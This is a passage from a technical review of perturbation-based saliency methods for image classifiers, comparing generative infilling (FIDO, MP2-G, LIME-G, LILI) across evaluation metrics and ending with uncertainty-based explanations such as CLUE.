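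The reply is reasonable, but the comparison was also uneven. Chang and colleagues tuned the cut-off for Grad-CAM and two other gradient methods on held-out images to minimise localisation error, but left FIDO's at 0.5. This helps Grad-CAM on localisation but may hurt it on the saliency metric, since a cut-off that suits large boxes may not suit small informative crops. Even so, a fixed central box scores better than Grad-CAM, which is not a good sign for the metric.

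Stray specks also have a large effect on both scores. Suppose a map on FIDO's 56-by-56 grid marks a centred block of 15 by 20 cells, which is 9.6% of the image. One extra cell in a corner expands the rectangle around the marked cells to 42% of the image and, if the probability stays the same, raises the saliency metric by 1.49, which is more than the gap between FIDO-CA and FIDO with a mean fill. Some of the benefit of generative infilling may therefore come from removing a few specks, which is useful but different from finding a better region.

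### Artefacts, replaced pixels and the ablation

Chang and colleagues measured the specks more directly on 1,971 images by computing the share of the region above 0.5 that lay outside the human-drawn box. FIDO-CA had the smallest share outside. Together with its high localisation error, this suggests that its regions are usually too small to match the boxes rather than in the wrong place. Using the boxes to count artefacts is a little awkward after rejecting them as a target, because the net around the tench would count as an artefact even if the classifier uses it.

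The pixel-replacement test used 1,533 correctly classified images and no bounding boxes. It ranked pixels by their value in the saliency map and replaced them, highest first, with content from the Contextual Attention GAN. The score was the number of pixels that had to be replaced to lower the log-odds by a given percentage of the drop measured when the GAN replaced the whole image. FIDO-CA needed the fewest pixels.

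One reason for caution is that the same GAN produced both the FIDO-CA maps and the replacements. Chang and colleagues concede that this may favour FIDO-CA, but point out that FIDO with the local and VAE fills also beat the heuristic fills. They also gave Fong and Vedaldi's algorithm the same penalty per pixel as FIDO. This probably put the older algorithm at a disadvantage, because it needs a penalty five times as large to produce maps of similar size.

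FIDO changed two things at once, the search and the fill. To separate them, Chang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one ingredient at a time, on 1,000 images. These are the saliency metrics:

| | Blur | Contextual Attention GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 1.097 | 0.535 |
| FIDO's search | 0.763 | −0.092 |

Changing only the search improves the score by 0.334, and changing only the fill improves it by 0.562. Changing both improves it by 1.189, more than the sum, so the two changes seem to work better together. The older search's score of 0.535 with the GAN is also generous, because it comes from the best of eight thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the same search scored 1.103 with the GAN, no better than with blur. On localisation, the GAN did not help FIDO, whose error was 52.1% with the GAN and 48.7% with blur.

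Infilling didn't bring the same benefit when the masks came from a trained network. Phang, Park and Geras trained such a network, much as Dabkowski and Gal had, and added FIDO's components (*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, 2020). For a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% without infilling and 39.4% with the Contextual Attention GAN. The saliency metric also worsened, from 0.04 to 0.11. A different inpainter, DFNet, improved the saliency metric to −0.03, but the localisation error was still 39.6%. Binary masks brought no major improvement either.

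A likely reason is that a network trained on many photographs has to produce masks that work in general. FIDO and the algorithm by Fong and Vedaldi optimise a separate mask for each photograph, so they can exploit quirks in the classifier's response to that photograph, which leaves more for realistic fills to correct.

### A rerun against a simpler search

The main independent test of FIDO-CA comes from Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They ran the released code, with its preservation objective, on 2,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. They compared it with their own MP2-G, a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game that uses the same GAN as FIDO-CA:

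1. Start with a mask of 28 by 28 cells and nothing hidden.
2. Compute how strongly the class probability responds to each cell of the mask.
3. Hide the two cells with the largest response.
4. Let the GAN fill everything hidden so far, and run the classifier on the result.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the probability falls to chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.003 for the 365 classes of Places365.
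6. Return the mask as the attribution map.

MP2-G grows the mask gradually, which keeps it small without a per-pixel penalty. It also drops the smoothness penalty, the random shifts and the fixed number of steps. MP2 is the same procedure with blur in place of the GAN. It stops when the probability falls to chance, but blurring the whole picture still left an average probability of 0.32 on the 2,000 ImageNet images. For some images, the mask can therefore cover the whole picture without meeting the stopping rule.

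Agarwal and Nguyen used localisation error, the saliency metric and the deletion metric, which Petsiuk and colleagues had introduced. The deletion metric sets pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower score is better. If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0 over the first fifth of the pixels, the score is 0.09, compared with 0.45 if the fall takes all the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant rather than blurring them because a good classifier can often make up for a small blurred area from its surroundings.

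| | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion metric, ImageNet | Deletion metric, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO-CA | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |
| MP2 (blur) | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |

MP2-G beats FIDO-CA in every column, and it also had the better saliency metric on both datasets. MP2 with plain blur (the middle row) already has 3.5 points of the 3.87-point lead in localisation, and the GAN adds the other 0.37 points, or about seven images out of 2,000. The GAN matters more on the deletion metric, where it provides about two thirds of the lead on ImageNet and nearly all of the small lead on Places365.

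The GAN also made the maps somewhat less sensitive to the mask size, which is an arbitrary setting. When Agarwal and Nguyen used masks of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side on ImageNet, the average rank correlation between the maps was 0.70 with the GAN and 0.52 with blur. Structural similarity between the maps was nearly the same, at 0.479 with the GAN and 0.476 with blur.

They write that MP2-G outperformed all the other algorithms on the deletion metric, but their own figures contradict this, since LIME with the same GAN scored 0.1171 on ImageNet and 0.1582 on Places365. The metric also paints flat colour over the picture, which is the problem generative infilling is supposed to solve. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue that any choice of replacement for the deleted pixels will favour some attribution methods over others.

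FIDO-CA's localisation error was 57.0% in Chang and colleagues' tests and 27.9% in Agarwal and Nguyen's. These figures aren't comparable, so it is safer to compare methods within each paper. Agarwal and Nguyen tuned the cut-off for every method and used only images that the classifier got right. A box around the whole image, which doesn't depend on any explanation method, was wrong for 59.7% of Chang and colleagues' images and 39.7% of Agarwal and Nguyen's, so that 20-point gap must come from the images or the scoring.

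No one seems to have rerun FIDO on photographs since, including in 2025 and 2026, so all of these scores come from an inpainter released in 2018. Chang and colleagues expected FIDO to improve as generative models did, which is plausible but untested.

### Should the inpainter replace the object or the background?

Agarwal and Nguyen attribute MP2-G's success partly to its deletion objective. Under a preservation objective, a good mask keeps the object, and the inpainter has to generate everything around it. The GAN wasn't trained for this, only to fill holes in otherwise complete photographs. Phang and colleagues note that the released version was trained only on rectangular holes.

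Agarwal and Nguyen took 50 photographs of birds and used another network to outline each bird. When the GAN replaced the bird, it produced plausible empty scenes, but when it replaced the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery.

Such a background could distort a preservation map. Feathers are evidence for a bird, so if FIDO-CA keeps one patch of feathers and the GAN copies them elsewhere, that patch might get a high score even though it would not be enough by itself. This cannot directly inflate the saliency metric, because the metric crops the original photograph.

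Chang and colleagues, by contrast, had found more artefacts in the maps with deletion. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because preservation could give less realistic filled images and still give cleaner maps.

The search procedures probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. FIDO starts by hiding about half the cells at random under either objective, so at first the GAN has the same scattered holes to fill. Deletion makes the GAN's task easier only later, once most cells stay visible. FIDO also adjusts all 3,136 probabilities together for 300 steps, which gives it many chances to find a pattern that lowers the score without removing the object.

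MP2-G starts from the intact photograph, so its first holes are tiny and surrounded by nearly the whole scene. The GAN works well under these conditions. MP2-G is also less able to find such patterns, because its cells are four times the area of FIDO's and it stops as soon as the probability reaches chance.

This explanation is untested, because neither paper scores FIDO-CA with deletion or MP2-G with preservation. But MP2 beat FIDO-CA on localisation and deletion without using the GAN, so at least part of the difference must come from something other than the GAN's poor backgrounds, such as the search, the mask size or the objective.

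Each metric also favors one of the objectives. Dabkowski and Gal describe their saliency metric as almost a direct translation of the preservation objective, while the deletion metric favors maps made with the deletion objective. In a photograph with two dogs, a correct preservation map may mark only one. Removing that dog leaves the other, so the probability stays high and the map gets a poor deletion score. This bias can't explain MP2-G's better result on the saliency metric, however.

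The objectives may also work best together. In Phang and colleagues' tests with a fixed classifier, the best single objective gave a localisation error of 39.7%, and combining preservation and deletion reduced it to 35.7%. Their deletion objective is to make the classifier uncertain over all classes, not just to lower the score of one. It therefore can't be met simply by raising the score of an unrelated class, which Chang and colleagues suspected of causing the artefacts.

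### When the fill resembles the original too closely

Popescu and colleagues use "over-regularisation" to mean the loss of evidence that the inpainter can restore. They wanted fills that are realistic but as different as possible from the original, so they generated them with a statistical technique called knockoffs.

A knockoff X̃ is a synthetic copy of the data X, made without looking at the labels. For any set S of features, swapping the originals in S with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged:

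$$(X, \tilde{X})_{\text{swap}(S)} \stackrel{d}{=} (X, \tilde{X})$$

An image that mixes original and knockoff pixels then has the same distribution as a real image, which is what FIDO's test images need. But the guarantee depends on how good the knockoffs are, and it applies to sets of pixels chosen without using the image, whereas FIDO uses the image to choose them.

Popescu and colleagues made their knockoff images with a VAE trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The procedure sets one pixel to zero, passes the image through the VAE, and takes that pixel's new value from the output. It repeats this for every other pixel in turn, each time starting from the partly altered image. FIDO uses the same knockoff image for every mask, so the fill no longer depends on which pixels are visible. The knockoff is often a different digit of similar shape, such as an 8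 for a 3.

They tested knockoffs on 2,966 correctly classified digits against two other fills: the black background value, and a VAE inpainter trained on 7-by-7 holes. With the preservation objective, the ranking by saliency metric depended on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Background value | VAE inpainter | Knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.266 | −0.440 | −0.418 |
| 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.334 | −0.391 |
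| 0.6 | −0.154 | −0.167 | −0.363 |

Knockoffs were the steadiest of the three fills on average, but results differed widely between digits. At a cut-off of 0.4, knockoffs did better on 0, 3 and 8 (for the 3s, −0.371 against 0.072 with the inpainter). The inpainter did better on the other digits except 1, where the two tied. Popescu and colleagues suggest that the knockoffs of 0, 3 and 8 usually come from the same three digits, so the changed strokes stay within the original outline. For other digits, the knockoff adds strokes outside the outline, which enlarges the rectangle. Localisation did not separate the fills, since nearly every rectangle was a hit.

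In these experiments, neither objective was consistently better when the search was held fixed. With the VAE inpainter, preservation had the better saliency metric at a cut-off of 0.4 (−0.440 against −0.385), but deletion did better at 0.6 (−0.354 against −0.167).

In a separate test with only 3s and 8s, the knockoff maps often marked the whole stroke that one would add or remove to change either digit into the other. The inpainter's maps marked a few pixels at the ends and curves. Popescu and colleagues take this as confirmation that generative fills miss relevant pixels. The result suggests this but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows which pixels the classifier needed, and a few at the end of a stroke may well be enough to tell a 3 from an 8. The saliency metric cannot show which maps are more accurate, because it rewards small regions and may even favour a map that leaves relevant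 pixels out.

Knockoffs also fail when the VAE produces a typical example of the same digit instead of a contrasting one, because the map then doesn't show what would change the prediction. This was more common with 5s and 6s, where the knockoff maps were noisier than the inpainter's. Popescu and colleagues doubt that compactness is the right test for this kind of explanation, and they put off testing photographs until someone has compared ways of generating knockoffs for images.

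## Choosing the model that fills the gap

FIDO's scores depended heavily on what filled the hidden region, and its best results came from an inpainter released in 2018. Any method that hides part of an image can use a generative fill, and researchers have since added one to simpler methods and tried newer inpainters. The newer models can produce much more realistic images, but these may still contain the object that the method meant to hide.

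### What fixed fills leave behind

Agarwal and Nguyen tested fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, replaced everything inside the outline, and ran the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 on the result. Inception-v3 had correctly classified 92.3% of the original photographs.

| Fill inside the outline | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
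| Grey | 13.3% |
| DeepFill-v1 | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur keeps the bird's rough colours, and all three fixed fills keep its silhouette. DeepFill-v1, the inpainter in FIDO-CA, removed more of the evidence than blur or grey did. Noise did better still by this measure, though this may be because it pushes the classifier towards some unrelated class rather than because it hides the bird well. Even a perfect fill wouldn't reduce the evidence to zero, because a marsh is real evidence for a wading bird. The classifier would still guess right more often than the one time in 1,000 expected by chance.

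Grey pushes the classifier towards unrelated classes. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 of the greyed-out copies that LIME makes, 500 from each of 200 photographs. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of them as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the labels were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, these three would make up 0.3%. With inpainted copies, the labels were spread almost evenly. The 200 photographs were not a random sample, so the percentage may differ for other photographs, but the same effect appears in single examples. In a picture of a freight car, greying out the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

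### Changing one step of the sliding patch and of LIME

SP-G is Agarwal and Nguyen's version of the sliding grey patch, in which DeepFill-v1 fills the square from its surroundings instead of leaving it grey. In their tests, both versions move a 29-by-29-pixel square in steps of three pixels, which gives 66 by 66 positions.

This made the maps less blurry around the object. When a larger patch of 53 by 53 pixels was placed entirely outside the object's bounding box, the probability changed by 0.09 on average if the patch was filled with grey and by 0.04 if it was filled by the inpainter. The localisation error fell from 41.9% with grey to 38.95% with the inpainter. Drawing a box around the whole image, which requires no explanation, gives an error of 39.7%, so grey did worse than this baseline and the inpainter only slightly better.

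LIME-G likewise changes only one step of LIME, filling the hidden superpixels with an inpainter instead of grey. The localisation error fell from 28.05% to 26.55%, a difference of 30 images out of 2,000, and the deletion metric improved from 0.1355 to 0.1171. The saliency metric barely changed. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that superpixels are so coarse that both versions often pick the same ones.

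Inpainting is also much harder in LIME-G than in SP-G. The patch in SP-G covers 1.7% of the image, and the rest of the scene is visible around it. LIME typically hides about half the superpixels at once, which leaves irregular holes across the image, but the released DeepFill-v1 was trained only on rectangular holes.

### A newer inpainter in LIME

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) introduces LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), which replaces DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter built for large holes. LaMa fills holes in a single pass, and its Fourier-based layers let each generated pixel depend on the whole image.

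To compare the realism of the altered copies, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). One runs a set of real images and a set of altered ones through Inception-v3, takes 2,048 numbers per image from a late layer, and fits a multidimensional normal distribution to each set. The squared distance between the two distributions is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{trace}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

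where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g those for the altered ones. With a single number per image, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower is more realistic. Lindl and colleagues used 10,000 photographs and five altered copies of each:

| Method | Fill | FID |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | mean colour of each superpixel | 30.5 |
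| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 |

An old inpainter can therefore produce images that are further from real photographs than flat colour fills are. Flat colour may have done better here partly because painting each superpixel in its mean colour keeps the rough colours of the scene. Lindl and colleagues also ran DeepFill from a PyTorch port rather than the original release that Agarwal and Nguyen used.

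The FID of 6.7 also needs careful interpretation because the altered copies came from the same photographs as the reference set. An inpainter that restored every hidden region perfectly would score zero, even though its output would hide nothing. FID does not measure whether the inpainter replaced a dog with a realistic lawn or with a realistic copy of the same dog.

The same ambiguity affects LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing a network's internal features. Agarwal and Nguyen treated a high LPIPS between the filled photograph and the original as a success because it meant the bird was gone. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, used inpainting to score explanations of tissue slides and treated a low LPIPS as a success because it meant the slide still looked natural. Both readings are sensible, but each covers only one of the two requirements for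 a good fill, which must look natural and remove the evidence.

The more realistic fills improved the maps only slightly, as measured by mean saliency metrics on 100 ImageNet photographs, where lower is better. The margin is the number of pixels by which Lindl and colleagues widened each hidden superpixel.

| Margin | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| 3 | | −1.699 | −1.816 |
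| 5 | | −1.647 | −1.733 |
| 8 | | −1.744 | −1.692 |

Every version with an inpainter beat LIME, but by at most 0.19, which is small compared with the 1.12 spanned by the middle half of LIME's scores. At a margin of 8 pixels, DeepFill even beat LaMa. Each photograph's score uses the best of 20 cut-offs, so these scores aren't comparable with FIDO's.

### Which version gives steadier maps?

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on one photograph can give different maps. Lindl and colleagues made ten maps for each of 100 photographs and used Kendall's W to measure how consistently the runs ranked the ten most heavily weighted superpixels. W is 1 if every run gives the same order and 0 if the runs do not agree at all. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723.

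Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite. With 50 superpixels, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.573 for LIME and 0.667 for LIME-G. With 150 superpixels it was 0.155 and 0.379. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Agarwal and Nguyen | Lindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's fill | grey | mean colour of each superpixel |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Runs per photograph | 5 | 10 |
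| Altered copies per run | 500 | 1,000, LIME's default |
| Compared | whole maps | order of the top ten superpixels |
| Margin with inpainting | none | 5 pixels |

The most likely cause is how LIME fills the hidden superpixels. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the instability to filling them with grey, because the classifier often gives the grey copies a probability near zero whichever superpixels are hidden. The linear model then has almost no variation to fit, so its weights are mostly chance. The newer experiment used mean colours, which keep the copies closer to the photograph, so LIME was probably more stable there. It also used twice as many copies, which would have made LIME more stable still. But nobody has run both fills in the same experiment.

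An inpainter can also make the maps less steady. Lindl and colleagues point out that the fill for one superpixel depends on which others are hidden, and LIME's linear model cannot represent that dependence. They also note that wider masks overlap. In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, the cases where LIME was steadier than LIME-G were mostly birds and medium-sized objects. In their examples of these cases, the inpainted copies kept a high probability whichever superpixels were hidden. This leaves the linear model with little to fit, as happens when the probability is always near zero.

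Maps that agree between runs can still be wrong, so agreement isn't enough to pick a fill. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing a flat colour on a photograph of a band-aid, and none of the resulting maps ranked the band-aid first. The map from LILI did, though this is one chosen example.

### The hidden object comes back

In another of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, a mask covered three rose hips but left a thin strip at their edges. LaMa used the strip to reconstruct the rose hips. The filled image looked excellent and the classifier's confidence stayed high, so the map would mark the rose hips as almost irrelevant.

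The remedy is to widen the masks. For each superpixel, the program traces the outline and adds every pixel within a small square around each point on it. It does this once per photograph, then combines the widened masks of the superpixels hidden in each copy. With an 8-pixel margin, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background.

However, the margin also hides parts of the neighbouring superpixels. For a square superpixel 30 pixels wide, a margin of 3 pixels enlarges the hidden area by 44%, and a margin of 8 more than doubles it. If a dog's nose lies just across the border, a patch of plain background may be credited with the nose's effect on the prediction. This could explain why LILI's scores were best at 3 pixels and worst at 8, though the differences are small.

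Leftover edges are one clue to a removed object, and the shape of the mask is another. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) shows inpainters rebuilding an object from that shape alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, identify shadows and similar objects nearby as further clues. Masks that cover only part of an object are especially risky. In one *GeoRemover* (2025) example, the model completed a partly masked object and produced an extra bottle. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (2022) avoided such masks in its tests because no inpainter of the time could fill them properly. LIME often produces partial masks because its superpixels cut objects into pieces.

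A good inpainter should restore a dog's hidden eye when the rest of the face is visible, so restoring a hidden part is not always an error. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the probability of "kuvasz", a white sheepdog, dropped when LIME-G hid the dog's eye, so the eye got a high score. DeepFill presumably failed to paint a convincing eye. A better inpainter would restore the eye, and the eye's score would fall even though the classifier hadn't changed. Maps made with different inpainters can therefore differ even when they explain the same classifier.

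### A new object appears

Inpainters can also fill a hole with something that was never in the picture. *ReMOVE* (2024) ran Stable Diffusion's inpainter on the same photograph with different random seeds. The inpainter often replaced the hidden object with a different one, and only some seeds gave plain background.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, in which the model restores randomly hidden parts of captioned images. These parts include whole objects that the caption doesn't mention, so the model learns to put objects in holes. Large holes add to the problem. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, kept their masks to at most half the image because, beyond that, Stable Diffusion often added another object of the requested class. They also found that it handles scattered single pixels badly. LIME hides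 about half of the image in scattered pieces, and so does FIDO, at least early in its search.

If the generative model adds a new object when it fills a hidden region, that region's attribution score is usually too high, because the object is evidence for another class and lowers the probability of the class being explained. If the object belongs to the class being explained, the probability can rise, and the hidden region then appears to have counted against that class. Scores that change sharply with the random seed are a warning sign of such added objects.

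Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *ERASCORE* that standard measures of image quality can rate invented content as natural if it is well rendered. Their measure checks whether each patch of the fill resembles something visible in the original photograph, and whether any object in the fill stands in front of the surface that should continue there. In one example, an inpainter filled a gap on a table with copies of balls from elsewhere in the scene. The copies looked right, but the depth check detected them because they stood well in front of the table's surface. The measure agreed with rankings by 117 people better than any of 29 alternatives did.

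But these researchers want to remove objects cleanly, and an explanation needs something slightly different. A lawn sometimes has a cat on it, so a model that samples lawns faithfully should sometimes paint a cat, just not too often. Wang and colleagues guide the model with a second network's blurry best estimate of the missing content. This reduces invented objects, but it may also reduce the legitimate variety that averaging over fills is meant to include.

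Inpainters such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX can also leave a visible seam. They compress the photograph into a code, fill the gap in that code and decode the result, which shifts the colours slightly. Wang and colleagues found such shifts in both indoor and outdoor scenes. Pasting the original pixels back around the fill leaves an edge along the mask, which brings back a little of the artificial look that inpainting was supposed to remove.

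### Unfamiliar subjects

An inpainter's training data may contain few images like the classifier's inputs. Cohen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 20 images of each ImageNet class and counted a class as known if a classifier recognised at least half of them. Of the 1,000 classes, 661 counted as known with one classifier and 704 with another.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied what a seal detector relies on in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the detected seals with the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and compared four inpainters by eye. They chose Stable Diffusion because LaMa and FLUX often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills. LaMa's good results on ImageNet evidently did not carry over to these photographs.

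When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 photographs. They report that mean confidence in the remaining eight fell from 0.696 to 0.108. But the detector only counts detections with a confidence of at least 0.40, so 0.108 must be the average over all 44 photographs, with zeros for the empty ones. The average for the eight would then be about 0.59, which is only about 0.1 lower than before. Perhaps part of a seal remained, or the inpainter painted something similar. A second seal that had been below the threshold may also have crossed it, since removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another.

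Replacing seals with boats went worse. In 24 of the 44 photographs, Stable Diffusion removed the seal but painted no boat. The detector labelled half of the 20 plausible boats as seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats and seals. That is possible, but two replacements that looked alike could also give opposite results, so a single fill per photograph is weak evidence.

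A further problem with medical images is that blur or noise can itself look like disease. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, therefore trained an inpainter only on healthy mammograms. Before using it, they tested how it affected the classifier's AUC, the chance that a scan with a mass gets a higher score than a healthy one. The AUC was 0.89 on the original scans and barely changed, to 0.88, after the inpainter replaced healthy tissue. It fell to 0.83 after the inpainter replaced tissue in the masses, a modest drop, perhaps because the randomly placed holes covered only part of each mass.

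With an inpainter trained only on healthy tissue, the method estimates what the prediction would be if the region were healthy, whereas the original definition treats the region as unknown. If half a tumour is still visible, a model trained on all scans would probably paint in the other half, and the map would miss the tumour. Training only on healthy tissue avoids this and probably gives an estimate closer to what a radiologist wants to know, as long as nobody reads the scores as averages over everything the region might have contained.

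### Setting up the fill

The inpainter is the first choice to make, because the other settings depend on its weaknesses. It should be trained on images like those the classifier sees. Major and colleagues' check is also worth copying. It involves filling regions that shouldn't matter to confirm that the predictions don't change, then filling regions that should matter and looking at the results, since FID alone would not reveal that the inpainter had restored the rose hips.

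If the inpainter takes a text prompt, the prompt is part of the choice too. A prompt such as "natural background" steers the fill with information that the visible pixels don't contain. This is useful for testing what happens without the object, but the fills are no longer samples based on the surroundings alone.

A tight mask reveals the object's silhouette and may leave a strip of its edge, while a wide one hides the neighbours. A plain rectangle reveals less about the shape and is quicker to make. On the seal photographs, using the detector's boxes instead of SAM outlines cut the average time per removal from 4.49 to 2.97 seconds. The 3-pixel margin that worked best for Lindl and colleagues is a reasonable starting point for superpixels on ImageNet photographs, but there is no reason to expect it to suit other image sizes.

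How many fills are needed depends on the method. LIME hides each superpixel in about half of its 1,000 copies, so one fill per copy is enough to average out most unrepresentative fills. Scoring a single region takes repeated fills. Suppose a classifier gives the original photograph a probability of 0.90. Four fills in five show lawn and give 0.84, and one in five shows an invented cat and gives 0.30. If the region's importance is the drop in probability, a single fill puts it at either 0.06 or 0.60. The average over many fills approaches 0.168, with a standard error of 0.07 after ten fills and 0.02 after a hundred.

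But drawing more samples doesn't correct the inpainter's bias. If only one such lawn in 200 really has a cat on it, the importance should be 0.063, and the estimate from this model won't converge to that value however many fills we draw. LaMa and DeepFill return the same fill every time for a given image and mask, so drawing more samples from them doesn't change the estimate at all.

Computing time also limits the choice of model. On an NVIDIA L40 graphics card, Lindl and colleagues needed about 4.4 seconds per map for LIME, 9 for LIME-G and 12 to 13 for LILI. Spread over LIME's 1,000 altered copies, LILI's extra time means that LaMa adds roughly 8 milliseconds per copy. At the seal study's speed of 3 seconds per image, those 1,000 copies would take 50 minutes and FIDO's 9,600 fills would take 8 hours. Diffusion inpainters that need only one denoising step, such as *OSOR* (2026), should reduce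 this difference in speed.

Another way to save time is to train a network that outputs the map directly. Lenis, Major and colleagues did this for mammograms in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020). They used a healthy-tissue inpainter only during training, and their network produced 75 maps per second. Training such a network is only worthwhile for someone with many similar images to explain. For a handful of photographs, it is faster to find the important regions with LaMa and then use a diffusion model to recheck only those regions. Ten fills for each of five regions would take two and a half minutes at the seal study's speed.

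## Explaining an input the model is unsure about

A good inpainter and a well-chosen mask help only if the image resembles the training data of both the inpainter and the classifier. Suppose a classifier trained on everyday photographs is given a chest X-ray and predicts "jellyfish" with a probability of 0.6. FIDO will still produce a map, but its inpainter was trained only on photographs, so the test images may look like neither X-rays nor photographs. Even an inpainter trained on X-rays wouldn't fix the map, because the prediction itself is arbitrary. The same network trained from a different random start might predict "umbrella".

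When a model is unsure about an input, explaining why it is unsure may be more useful than explaining why it predicted a particular label. CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) finds a similar, realistic input on which the model is confident, and uses the difference between the two inputs as the explanation.

### Attribution maps on unfamiliar inputs

Attribution maps can look sensible even when the input is completely unfamiliar to the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. For the same picture, they compared maps from a network trained on clothes with maps from networks trained only on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet.

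Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps from the clothes network and the digit network looked alike, with a structural similarity of 0.69, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was −0.003, so they ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. LIME's maps had a structural similarity of 0.46 and a rank correlation of −0.01. The maps probably look alike because they trace the outline of the garment, whether or not the network was trained on clothes.

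A few methods did give correlated rankings. Guided backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass through the network, reached a correlation of 0.51. This isn't reassuring, because Adebayo and colleagues also found that randomizing the weights in the network's upper layers barely changes its maps. None of the 15 methods used a generative fill, so FIDO was not tested here.

In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. When the model classified dog breeds missing from its training data, the testers rejected it because the labels were wrong, not because of the maps. People who know dogs can spot wrong labels, but this is much harder with an unfamiliar kind of scan.

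A newer test seems to show that the maps also become less accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) evaluated explanations of a bird species classifier with the insertion metric. This metric reverses the deletion metric by revealing an image's regions in order of importance, so higher scores are better. An existing method that selects superpixels one at a time scored 0.725 on familiar birds, 0.523 on another bird collection, 0.368 on distorted copies of the familiar birds and 0.311 on pictures of objects other than animals.

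Part of this fall may come from the classifier's lower probabilities rather than from the maps. If the classifier gives a familiar bird a probability of 0.9 and an unfamiliar one 0.4, even a perfect map will usually get a lower insertion score on the unfamiliar bird. The deletion scores, where lower is better, improved on all three unfamiliar collections, as expected if the probabilities were low throughout. For the objects, it isn't clear what a good map would show, since no bird species is correct. Gupta and colleagues propose a method that avoids regions where small random changes to the network's weights make its gradients erratic. It recovered 16% of the fall on the other bird collection, 9% on the objects and 3% on the distorted copies.

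### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be unsure because the input is ambiguous or because the model has seen too little similar data. Ambiguity causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data doesn't remove. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the model has seen. Too little similar data causes epistemic uncertainty, which training on more of that data would reduce.

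An ordinary network has one set of weights, so it can't show how much its prediction would vary between equally good networks. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over weights. In practice, a BNN averages the predictions of a sample of weight sets. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) used 300 sets for handwritten digits and 100 for tabular data.

For a classifier, they measure total uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction:

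$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is whatever remains:

$$H_{\text{epistemic}} = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

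where p^(m) is the prediction from weight set m, and M is the number of sets. In an invented example with two classes, the same averaged prediction of 50 to 50 can come about in two ways:

| Individual predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight set gives 50 to 50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 99 to 1, half give 1 to 99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In the top row, the input is ambiguous under every weight set. In the bottom row, each weight set gives a nearly certain prediction, but the predictions conflict, so the training data must not have determined the answer. For models that predict a number, the same split uses variances. The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part.

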